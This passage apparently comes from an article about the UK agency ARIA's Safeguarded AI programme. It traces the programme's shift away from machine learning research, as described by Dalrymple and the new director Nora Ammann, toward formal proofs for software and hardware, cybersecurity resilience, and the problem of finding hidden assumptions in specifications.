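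ARIA has since cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research in the programme. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. By January 2026 he was pessimistic about assurance in general. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to assume that advanced AI is reliable is "not likely to materialise in time", and that controlling the damage is the next best thing.

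Nora Ammann, the new programme director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

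Starting with software makes sense partly because it avoids much of the world-model problem. A program is already a formal object, so a proof about it needs fewer assumptions about the world than a proof about traffic or disease. There is also a precedent in an earlier US military programme, where verified software components withstood determined attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

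The same question arises as the programme moves towards power grids, transport and medical devices. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. A credibility profile could organise part of that search. For climate, epidemic and economic models, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Observations would still be needed to check a climate model's forecasts, because a proof of consistency could show only that the model never contradicts itself.
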